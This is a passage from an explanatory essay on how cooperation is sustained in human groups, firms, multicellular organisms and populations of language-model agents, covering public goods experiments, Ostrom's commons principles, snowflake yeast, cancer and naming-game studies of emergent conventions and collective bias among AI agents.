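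The difference lay mainly in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in some cities punished generous players as harshly as free riders. Revenge is a likely reason, since in most cities players engaged in more antisocial punishment after being punished themselves. They didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was a high contributor. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

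That correlation overstates the effect of antisocial punishment. Contributions in those cities were already lower in the first round, before any punishment, so the students may have expected less of one another from the start. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. With only one group of students per city, researchers can't tell which of these conditions matters.

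The effect of punishment depends on the game as well as on the people playing it. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, such as group size and the number of rounds, in 360 combinations with 7,100 online participants. To compare games, they scored each group's earnings on a scale from 0, what the group would earn if nobody contributed, to 1, what it would earn if everybody contributed everything. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered the earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63. The second wave repeated each of 20 new games 8 to 12 times. The game with the largest fall went from 0.72 without punishment to 0.40 with it, and the game with the largest rise went from 0.63 to 0.81.

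Whether players could chat was the best predictor of how well punishment worked. When the researchers scrambled this information, their statistical model's prediction error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat, so the improvement over time in Zurich, where they couldn't, may not be typical. How much damage a punishment did relative to its cost hardly mattered. These results are hard to guess in advance, as none of the 553 people who tried to forecast the second wave, including 53 academics, did better than the model.

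### What members need to know about each other

Groups can also sustain cooperation without fines if members base their actions on what others have done. The simplest way is conditional cooperation, in which people contribute if the others do. A conditional cooperator only has to know the group's total. But Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, argue that contributions decline because many people want to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose everyone starts at 10 tokens and then gives 80% of the previous round's average. Contributions fall to 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth, though nobody set out to free ride completely. The 80% is illustrative, but any figure below 100% produces a decline.

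Repeated play gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate. Suppose the four players contribute everything until someone holds back, and nothing after that. If the game continues after each round with probability *q*, a free rider gains 44 − 32 = 12 tokens now and loses 32 − 20 = 12 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *q*/(1 − *q*), so contributing is the better choice if *q* is greater than one half. Players again need only the total, which shows that somebody held back but not who, so when everyone stops contributing, the players who didn't hold back lose too.

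The players also must not know which round is the last. If they do, selfish players will contribute nothing in that round, whatever happened before. They then have nothing to lose by free riding in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The Zurich students knew there would be ten rounds. Without punishment, those in stable groups contributed about twice as much as those in changing groups, but their contributions still fell over the rounds.

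Reputation requires much more information. Members have to recognise an individual, know how she treated others, and be able to treat her differently because of it. Fehr and Gächter prevented this by shuffling the order of contributions on the screen, so a player couldn't tell whether the person who gave nothing this round had also given nothing in the last. Outside the laboratory, people can often tell. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of the 1984 British miners' strike, in which football teams, bands and choirs expelled men who had broken the strike, and chapel congregations made them sing alone. This punishment required little sacrifice from the strikers, but it depended on everyone in the village knowing who had gone back to work.

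### The alpine pastures of Törbel

A shared pasture creates the same problem as the public goods game. A family that adds a cow gets all of its milk, but every family's animals have less grass. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders would therefore ruin any pasture they held in common, and many scholars concluded that only private or government ownership could save it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disagreed. One of the main cases in her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting did fieldwork there in 1970 and 1971, according to Global Geneva's *Törbel*.

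Families in Törbel own their fields and hay meadows privately but share the summer pastures and forests. In 1483 the villagers put their rules for the common land into a treaty, which gave no pasture rights to outsiders, even those who bought land in the village. A rule from 1517 allows each family to send only as many cows up the mountain as it can feed over the winter. Winter hay comes mostly from a family's own meadows, so neighbours can estimate how many cows the family is allowed to send.

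The villagers count the cows at the start of the summer to determine each family's share of the cheese, so monitoring the pasture takes little extra work. A local official fines anyone who sends too many cows. He keeps half of each fine, so he has a reason to punish, unlike the selfish player in the public goods game. The cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules and elect officials, and each owner helps maintain the paths and huts roughly in proportion to the number of cows they send.

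Haller, Gerber and colleagues, in *Ostrom's legacy of robustness and the 'Swiss commons lab'*, object that this account leaves out power and history. Conflicts helped create these institutions, and too little attention goes to who was excluded. They also note that Swiss law recognises common property and that the state now subsidises the work. They think common management of Swiss pastures and forests could not continue without this money. Törbel therefore shows that users can manage a pasture for centuries, but not that they could do so today without outside support. Haller and colleagues also note that Hardin's pasture was open to everyone, which Törbel's never was.

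### How well Ostrom's principles hold up

Ostrom compared many such cases and proposed eight design principles that long-lasting institutions shared. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases. It split three of the principles in two, making eleven conditions. The table counts only cases where the study reported both the outcome and whether the condition held.

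| Condition | Held in successful cases | Held in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users' benefits match their contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
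| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Governments accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small groups belong to larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common in the successes. The difference was largest for the condition that monitors are users or answer to them. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why this might matter. In one, the users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

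Of the 91 studies, the 31 that never mentioned the principles were, if anything, slightly more favourable to them than the rest. This counts against the concern that researchers who believed in the principles might have looked harder for them in thriving villages.

Counting cases still can't show what causes success. A study in the Kumaon Himalaya found that forests were in better condition where villagers hired a guard for more months, while another study of 95 Indian communities found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The second team concluded that villagers hire guards because their forest is in trouble. Other principles could be results of cooperation rather than causes of it, since a group that already cooperates will find it easier to hold meetings and settle disputes.

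A third factor might also produce both the rules and the success. In a district of western Zimbabwe, people preferred negotiating to imposing sanctions. The village that seemed to manage its water best also did well at farming and held frequent, cheerful social events, so its members may just have got on well. The conditions also tend to occur together, and because Cox and colleagues analysed them one at a time, their table can't show which are essential. The Zurich experiments avoid these problems because the experimenters decided who could punish and when, but the experiments lasted only two hours.

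### How firms manage without team spirit

Unlike villagers in Törbel, who live beside the same families for generations, employees of a large firm may hardly know each other and may plan to leave within the year. Most of them still do their work, partly because of contracts. When Ana and Ben shared the proceeds of a job, working hard took effort worth 4 to each of them, but each received only half of the 6 that their own hard work brought in. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that no way of dividing all the proceeds among the members solves this kind of problem in general, and that an outsider can help.

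Suppose an owner pays Ana and Ben 6 each if the job brings in the full 12, and keeps everything if it brings in less. If Ben works hard, Ana gets 2 by working and nothing by slacking, so she works. But if she expects him to slack, she slacks too, because working would lose her 4. The contract has turned their dilemma into a coordination problem, like Hi-Lo. It also gives the owner a bad incentive, because he earns 6 if exactly one of them slacks and nothing if both work.

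Roles make slacking easier to trace. If Ana is responsible for the roof and Ben for the wiring, the group can trace a leak to Ana, whereas the proceeds alone would not show who had slacked. When individual contributions are harder to trace, someone has to monitor the team. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this monitor should keep whatever is left after paying the others, so that he gains by monitoring well. Törbel's official has a similar incentive.

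Firms usually punish slacking with dismissal, which hurts only if the job is better than the alternatives. If slacking is worth 4 to Ana and the owner catches it one time in five, the job must be worth over 20 more to her than her best alternative to deter her. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this reasoning in 1984 to explain why firms might pay more than it takes to fill a job. Workers can also leave, which limits what a firm can demand of them and affects who stays. Edward Lazear reported in 2000 that output per worker rose by 44% when the American company Safelite began paying its windscreen installers per windscreen instead of per hour. About half of the gain came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from changes in who worked there.

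Colleagues can also enforce effort without a contract. In *Peers at Work*, Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague joined the shift, but only if that colleague could see them. The effect was stronger among colleagues whose shifts often overlapped. This fits concern about reputation better than loyalty to the supermarket, which would not depend on who was looking.

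### Does identification add anything?

Employees who identify more strongly with their organisation perform somewhat better. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Michael Riketta found that identification had a correlation of 0.17 with how well people did their assigned work and 0.35 with doing more than the job required. The first figure means that identification accounts for about 3% of the variation in how well people do assigned work. The stronger correlation with unassigned work makes sense, because a contract can't reward help that nobody thought to specify.

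These correlations don't show that identification improves performance, since people may also come to identify with a firm because they do well there. In 1994, Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper reviewed research on a related property, group cohesiveness. They found that performance seemed to affect cohesiveness more than the reverse, and that commitment to the task mattered more than liking the other members or taking pride in the group.

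Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Managing Diversity by Creating Team Identity* (2005), Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman tried various ways to make people feel like a team, then had them play a repeated public goods game. Assigning people to a team was not enough to overcome self-interest, but the methods meant to create stronger identification reduced free riding. Identification can therefore increase cooperation, though probably not enough for a firm to do without pay and monitoring.

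### Conditions to check in any group

Five conditions recur in the experiments, the villages and the firms. None of them refers to human psychology, so we can also ask whether they hold for other kinds of agents.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Stable membership | Are members likely to deal with each other again, without knowing which occasion will be the last? |
| Recognisable individuals | Can members connect what someone does today with what she did before, and can they stop her from returning under a new name? |
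| Observable acts | Can someone with a stake in the result find out cheaply what each member did? |
| Sanctions that hurt | Does the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, outweigh the gain from cheating? Does someone have a reason to impose it? |
| A voice in the rules | Can the members discuss the rules, and can they change them? |

A group doesn't always need all five. The Zurich students who changed groups every round had no stable membership, no way to recognise each other and no say in the rules, but punishment still kept their contributions at about 12 tokens. Many firms give their employees little voice and rely on pay and the threat of dismissal. The evidence for voice is also the least direct, because it comes from field cases and from experiments by Alsobay and colleagues in which chat helped but players couldn't change the rules.

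People often punish out of anger even when it leaves them worse off, so it is easy to overlook who in a human group has a reason to punish. Some people also gain from enforcing the rules. Törbel's official gets half the fine, and a firm's owner gets the profits. A group whose members neither get angry nor gain from enforcing the rules could meet every other condition on the list and still leave free riders unpunished.

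## Biological evidence on how individuals become parts of a larger individual

Some thirty trillion cells cooperate in a human body for decades, although they don't get angry at a cell that divides too often and aren't paid to enforce rules. Biologists explain this cooperation by natural selection, and much of the explanation concerns how groups of cells form and reproduce.

### What makes a group a new individual

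In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that life became more complex through a small number of major evolutionary transitions. In most of these, things that could once reproduce on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, bacteria that lived inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy, and single-celled organisms evolved into animals and plants. Their list also included the change from primate societies to human societies with language. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics object to this item because people have not merged into a higher-level individual.

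*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a group to count as a larger individual. The members can reproduce only as part of the group, and they conflict so little that we can treat the group as one organism maximising its own fitness (its success at leaving descendants). The paper classifies some familiar groups as follows.

| Group | Members need the group to reproduce? | Negligible conflict? |
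|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime mould | No | No |
| Human society | No | No |

By this standard, a firm or a nation is not an individual, even if it passes Dennett's test for being an agent. West and colleagues also say that treating a group as a single maximising agent is a heuristic, which can work for some traits and fail for others. In one ant species, the colony forages as if it were one agent, but the queen and the workers conflict over how many males and females to raise.

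Division of labour can make members dependent on the group. Some algae related to *Volvox* live in colonies where small cells beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat and large cells reproduce. The biologist Richard Michod describes such cases as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the colony. Suppose we score a cell from 0 to 1 on staying afloat and on reproducing, and multiply the scores because a cell living alone must do both. A specialist in either task scores 1 × 0 = 0. But a colony with equal numbers of each specialist averages 0.5 on both tasks, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If generalists score only 0.4 on each task, because doing one makes a cell worse at the other, a colony of them scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The colony of specialists does better, though none of its cells could leave descendants if it lived alone.

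The philosopher Samir Okasha says a group's fitness can mean either the average number of offspring its members leave or the number of new groups it produces. A large colony that never founds another can be fit in the first sense but not the second, and a completed transition to a larger individual requires the second. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that natural selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates. In a transition, groups form such a population, while the cells inside each group lose much of their capacity to evolve in competition with one another.

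### Selection within groups and among them

Multilevel selection is natural selection acting simultaneously among individuals within groups and among groups. Suppose two groups have ten members each, and each member leaves 1 + 3*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its group. Helping reduces a cooperator's own number of offspring by 0.5, and offspring resemble their parents.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
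|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 23.2 of 30 (77%) | 2.2 of 15 (15%) | 25.4 of 45 (56%) |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total population. A defector always does better than a cooperator in the same group, but most cooperators live in group A, where everyone does well.

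An equation named after George Price separates the two effects. *The Price Equation Program* gives this version:

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

The left side is the change in the overall share of cooperators. A group's relative fitness, *w*, is its average number of offspring per member divided by the population average. The first term on the right is the covariance between a group's relative fitness and its share of cooperators, and it is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second term is the average change within groups, weighted by their relative fitness.

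Members leave an average of 3 offspring in group A, 1.5 in group B and 2.25 overall, so *w* is 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The first term is +0.100 and the second is −0.036. Their sum is 0.064, so the share of cooperators rises from 50% to about 56%.

This gain doesn't last if the groups keep growing by the same rule. The overall share of cooperators climbs to 65% after three generations, as A's descendants outnumber B's. But by then almost everyone belongs to A, where the cooperators' share is still falling, and by the eighth generation the overall share is below 50%. Mixing the offspring into two new groups that each have 56% cooperators doesn't help either, because the first term is then zero and the overall share falls to 51%. But if the offspring form equally large groups with 86% and 26% cooperators, it rises to 63%. Cooperation can therefore keep spreading only if something keeps producing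 groups with different shares of cooperators.

Kinship can help individuals become parts of a larger individual, because relatives tend to be alike. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *r* measures how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. Biologists argued for decades over whether kin selection or group selection explains altruism. *Price's equation made clear* argues that both describe the same process, so the two sides had little real disagreement.

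The most extreme case is a group that grows from a single founder. Its members are either all cooperators, who leave 3.5 offspring each, or all defectors, who leave 1 each. Defectors cannot exploit cooperators until a new mutation puts both types in the same group.

### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, tested whether single cells would evolve into groups if selection favoured large size. They grew ten populations of single-celled yeast in shaken tubes. Each day they let the cells settle and moved only those at the bottom to fresh food. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and after 60 transfers snowflake-shaped clusters dominated every population. These clusters were 34% fitter than single cells under these conditions, but apparently about 10% less fit without the settling step.

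The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division, so the cells in a cluster are all closely related. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation can cause this attachment. Each piece that breaks off descends from one cell, which removes most genetic conflict without any policing.

Ratcliff and colleagues then varied the settling time. With only five minutes to sink, clusters evolved to more than double their size before reproducing, so selection had changed the timing of cluster reproduction, a trait that no single cell has. A simple division of labour also appeared, in which up to 2% of the cells died early and served as breaking points. This let a large cluster release more offspring, each smaller relative to the parent. When the researchers used acetate to kill more cells in an early strain, its offspring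 shrank from 40% of the parent's size to less than 30%. This supports the view that cell death causes the smaller offspring and is not just a side effect of large clusters.

A longer experiment produced clusters visible to the naked eye. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) selected snowflake yeast for size over 600 daily rounds. In all five populations that grew without using oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000. The cells became longer and their branches wrapped around one another, which held a cluster together even when individual bonds broke. The clusters' material went from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood. Yeast that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because cells deep inside a large cluster get too little oxygen.

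These experiments show that the first steps towards a new individual can happen quickly, but the researchers imposed the selection for size every day. Selection by settling also favors large clusters, and being large requires much less coordination than finding food or escaping a predator. Even a yeast cluster of half a million cells has nothing like an animal's organs.

The way a group forms affects how it evolves. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) evolved 20 populations of snowflake yeast and 20 of a yeast whose separate cells clump together. The two types began with almost the same genes and went through the same daily growth and settling for 24 weeks. When tested alone, the evolved clumping yeast sank 12 times faster than its ancestor, and the evolved snowflake yeast sank 1.3 times faster. But when the evolved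 strains competed against their ancestors, the snowflake yeast was 28% fitter during settling, while the clumping yeast's 3% advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

The clumps contained both evolved cells and their competitors. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that every group is pure, five clumping strains averaged 0.06, while the snowflakes scored 1. A cell that made its clump sink faster therefore also carried down its competitors, and selection mostly favoured cells that divided quickly. Clonal groups have a disadvantage too, because a useful mutation stays confined to a few clusters and is more likely to disappear by chance.

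### Bacteria that reproduce through cheats

Groups that grow from one cell still acquire mutations, and some of these produce cheats, which benefit from the group without contributing to it. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and colleagues studied one way to deal with cheats in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some mutants of this bacterium make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of still liquid. The mat gives its members access to oxygen, but making the glue slows their growth. Cheats stop making the glue, so they grow faster while still getting the oxygen. When there are too many of them, the mat collapses.

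Hammerschmidt and colleagues rewarded lineages that kept producing new mats, and compared two life cycles. In one, they purged the cheats and started each new mat from cells that made glue. In the other, the cheats founded the next generation, and their descendants had to switch back to making glue. The mats in the second life cycle, but not the first, evolved a genetic switch between the two states and became better at producing new mats even as their cells became less fit. Like an egg or sperm cell, a cheat in the second life cycle leaves the body and starts a new one. In Innovations Report's *From single cells to multicellular life*, Paul Rainey, one of the researchers, suggests that eggs and sperm may have originated this way.

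The team interpreted the result as fitness "decoupling", meaning that the fitness of the mats had separated from that of their cells. Several of them later rejected this interpretation. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two can't separate if researchers measure both over the same period. If every mat contains a million cells and the number of mats doubles in each generation, the number of cells must double too. The apparent decline in cell fitness comes from comparing how fast cells divide over a few days with how well mats reproduce over a whole life cycle.

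They propose tracking traits instead. Early in a transition, a cell may have to give up growth to help its group, but later mutations can break this trade-off and improve both. Tracking traits is a better test because it doesn't require a group to have a fitness independent of its cells. The experiment is still evidence that selection on mats can change how cells develop, but it doesn't show that fitness moved from one level to another.

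In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested whether the bacterial lineages also need to stay separate while they disperse, by making cells from different lineages compete during this phase. Traits that made cells grow faster then spread at the expense of traits that helped the mats, as we would expect from the Price equation when groups lose their differences.

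### How organisms and colonies limit conflict

Most animals start as one fertilised egg, so a mutation in the egg ends up in almost every cell of one offspring, where it can't gain by exploiting cells that lack it. West and colleagues point out that animals, plants and other organisms whose cells can't live alone evolved only where cells stay together after dividing. Slime moulds, whose separate cells gather when food runs out, never became organisms of this kind.

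Many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutant skin cell that divides excessively therefore can't pass its mutation to the animal's offspring. This reduces the evolutionary benefit of cheating, though the cell can still harm the body. Setting aside a germ line early isn't essential for a complex organism, since plants can make flowers from tissue that was growing leaves.

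Insect colonies begin with something similar to a single cell. Those whose workers can't reproduce outside the colony all evolved from species in which females mated with one male for life or reproduced without mating. If a worker's parents mate only with each other, she is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring. Raising either passes on her genes equally well, so natural selection can favour staying to help if she can raise siblings even slightly more efficiently.

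Honeybee queens now mate with many males, and workers have a conflict over whose sons the colony raises. Males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can produce a son without mating. Her relatedness to her own son is 0.5, compared with 0.25 to a brother, so she can pass on more of her genes by laying eggs. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male, but 0.15 if the queen mated with ten who fathered equal numbers of workers. With ten mates, a worker therefore does better if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons.

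Honeybee workers therefore destroy one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Unlike the students in Zurich who punished free riders at their own expense, a bee gains genetically from policing. Policing works so well that natural selection now favours workers who hardly try to reproduce. In *Melipona* bees, by contrast, 5 to 14% of the females compete to become queens, far more than the colony needs.

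West and colleagues nevertheless think policing played a limited role in the origin of new individuals. Bees had already come to depend on their colonies while queens mated with one male for life, before queens began mating with many. The benefit of extra policing may also level off before policing eliminates all conflict. This is a good reason to distinguish how a group forms from how it stays together. However, the evidence comes from comparing living species, and West and colleagues describe many of their ideas as tentative.

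Animals also police their cells. A damaged cell can kill itself, and the immune system attacks some cells that become abnormal. In 2011 Eric Engels and colleagues reported that American organ-transplant recipients, who take drugs to suppress their immune systems, developed cancer about twice as often as the general population. Some of this excess occurs because a weakened immune system also fails to control viruses that cause cancer, so the full excess overstates how much cancer the immune system prevents by attacking tumours directly.

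Kinship can't align the interests of partners from different species, which is a limitation of using multicellular life as a model for AI. Some of these partners are instead passed to the next generation together. Mitochondria pass from mother to offspring inside the egg, so they usually reach the next generation only if their host reproduces. Other partnerships rely on rewards and penalties. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and one squid species expels bacteria that don't glow. Both partnerships involve lasting cooperation, but neither has merged the partners into a single individual, and West and colleagues doubt that penalties alone can suppress conflict enough to do so.

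### Cancer as a breakdown of cooperation

Policing sometimes fails, as it does in cancer. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation between cells. Cancer cells keep dividing when they should stop, survive when they should die, stop doing their specialised jobs, take more than their share of resources and damage the environment around them. The combination of failures varies between species, but Aktipis and colleagues found disorganised growth with a loss of specialisation in every form of multicellular life they reviewed.

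The Price equation helps explain why bodies haven't eliminated cancer. Within a body, selection favours cells that divide faster than their neighbours, sometimes over years, and these cells leave more descendants. Selection among bodies acts only through differences in how many children people have. Most cancers appear after people have had their children, so selection against them is weak.

The tumour's gain usually ends when the body dies, because a child grows from one egg and one sperm and does not inherit its parent's tumour. A few rare cancers do spread between bodies, such as a facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass to one another by biting. These cancers have their own life cycle and can evolve over many hosts. An ordinary tumour evolves from scratch in each body, so "cheating" describes its effect on the body and doesn't imply a strategy inherited from earlier tumours.

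Cancer cells may also form groups. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection among clusters of cancer cells could favour clusters whose cells share growth factors or divide labour. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the yeast experiments, which show that selection for clusters can quickly produce simple cooperation. If such groups form, their interests would be opposed to those of the body around them.

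### Levin's claim that cells share larger goals

Natural selection can explain why cells cooperate, but not how they determine what to build. The biologist Michael Levin thinks electrical signals are an important part of the answer. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019), he proposes defining an individual by its ability to pursue goals at an appropriate scale. A single cell might regulate only its own chemistry, while a connected group could work towards the shape of a whole limb.

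Many animal cells connect through gap junctions, channels that let small molecules and electrical currents pass directly from one cell into the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* gives the example of calcium that enters a cell after an injury and spreads to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium shows which cell it came from, so a neighbour can't distinguish the other cell's injury from its own. On this account, the cells remain as selfish as before but belong to a larger self, in which harm to one affects the others.

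Levin's laboratory has tested some of these ideas on flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. When the researchers briefly blocked gap junctions in cut fragments, some regrew with a head at each end. Pieces later cut from these two-headed worms also regrew two heads, without further treatment or any change to their genes. Other treated fragments regrew into normal-looking worms, but when the researchers cut those worms again, some of the pieces grew two heads. The tissue had evidently kept some record of which body to build that was not visible in its shape.

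Experiments on frogs support the same conclusion. Changing the voltage of certain cells in an embryo caused eyes to form in unusual places, such as the gut. Tadpoles with misplaced facial organs often still developed fairly normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths. The laboratory also gave tadpole cells tumour-causing genes, and changing the cells' voltage reduced the number of tumours even though the genes were still active.

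These results are good evidence that electrical signals between cells affect what tissues build, but they don't settle whether tissues have goals. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and we can explain this without saying the ball has a goal. A network of cells could similarly settle into one of two stable electrical patterns, one leading to a worm with one head and the other to a worm with two. "Goal" may then be a loose name for the state the network settles into.

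Levin can reply that the word "goal" is useful for prediction. The tadpole's organs reach roughly the right positions from unusual starting points, as an agent with a target would, and a researcher can trigger the growth of an eye without specifying what every cell should do. By Dennett's test, this counts in his favour, though attributing goals to a tissue that regrows one shape yields far fewer predictions than attributing them to a person. Under the stricter test of Jørgensen and colleagues, the cells would have to change their rules for responding when circumstances change, and ending up in the same place doesn't show whether they do. The case for collective goals would be stronger if describing tissue this way predicted results that a model of its electrical states did not.

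Members of a group can also exchange signals without having the same interests. West and colleagues note that cheats can exploit communication by sending false signals or ignoring true ones, unless the members have a common interest or something else keeps signals honest. A mutant cell could close its gap junctions and use the resources around it for its own growth, and many tumour cells do have fewer working junctions than healthy cells. Cells in a body can usually rely on one another's signals because they descend from the same egg. Connecting unrelated cells through gap junctions would let them coordinate but would not remove the advantage of cheating.

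## Experiments on shared norms and coordination among AI agents

AI agents that run on the same language model have a common origin, as the cells of a body do. Researchers have begun to test what groups of these agents do when no one has told them to form a group. Most of these experiments test coordination, since the agents in them gain nothing by cheating.

### How a population settles on one letter

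A convention is an arbitrary way of acting that everyone in a group follows and expects others to follow, such as shaking hands as a greeting. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents form conventions in the naming game, which researchers had already used with people.

- A computer picks two agents at random from a population of 24.
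- Each agent picks one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
- If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
- The pair splits up and the computer picks another. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points it won or lost.

The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a population, so an agent has a reason to match its partner but not to bring about agreement among all 24. The populations still settled on a shared letter. Each population ran on one of four models from 2023 and 2024. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

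Agreement spreads because agents repeat what worked. In a version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after one success and switched 97.3% of the time after one failure. A letter that gets ahead by chance comes up in more encounters, so more agents succeed with it and repeat it, until the other letters disappear.

### A bias that first moves don't reveal

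Some letters won much more often than others, although equally good letters should win equally often. In the two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents picked M on 50.8% of their first moves, which is consistent with chance, but M still won more often in their populations.

The bias comes from how an agent responds to its history. Suppose an agent has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M. It picks M next 84.8% of the time. If we swap the letters in that history, it picks Q only 45.1% of the time. The two percentages would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. Over all likely histories, the chance of picking M rises to 56.3% by the third move. M then appears in more successes, which makes agents pick it more often.

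In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with 11 pairs of words and four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o. They measured how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate large populations with little computation. The simulations closely matched games between real agents. Interaction strengthened some preferences, created others and reversed a few. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

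Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the researchers increased the population size. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but their effects average out in a large one. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

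The simulations show that a researcher can predict the collective bias from a single model, but only by testing it with histories as well as with an empty memory. They also suggest that shared training contributes to the bias, because all the agents in a population had the same lopsided response to history, so every encounter could push the population in the same direction. Some of these biases might cancel out in a population that mixed several models, but neither study tested such a population.

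### Can remembered games explain the conventions?

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. Once a population had agreed on a letter, they introduced agents that always played the other one. If there were enough of these committed agents, the rest switched. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. In a similar experiment with people, about 25% was enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents.

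Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just be reproducing information about such games from their training data. They described the game's payoffs to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that has succeeded. Replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols probably wouldn't rule this explanation out, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

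*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the original researchers, answers that the models they questioned took the game to have one opponent, not a population. If agents always stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Knowing the textbook strategy also doesn't explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 populations drop Q on their own.

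This reply is convincing about the population, but Barrie and Törnberg may still be right that the individual agents' habit of repeating a success could well come from training. People also learn such habits, and Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes that game theory predicts. The populations did form conventions, but this isn't evidence that the agents wanted to belong to anything.

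### When a majority overrides a preference

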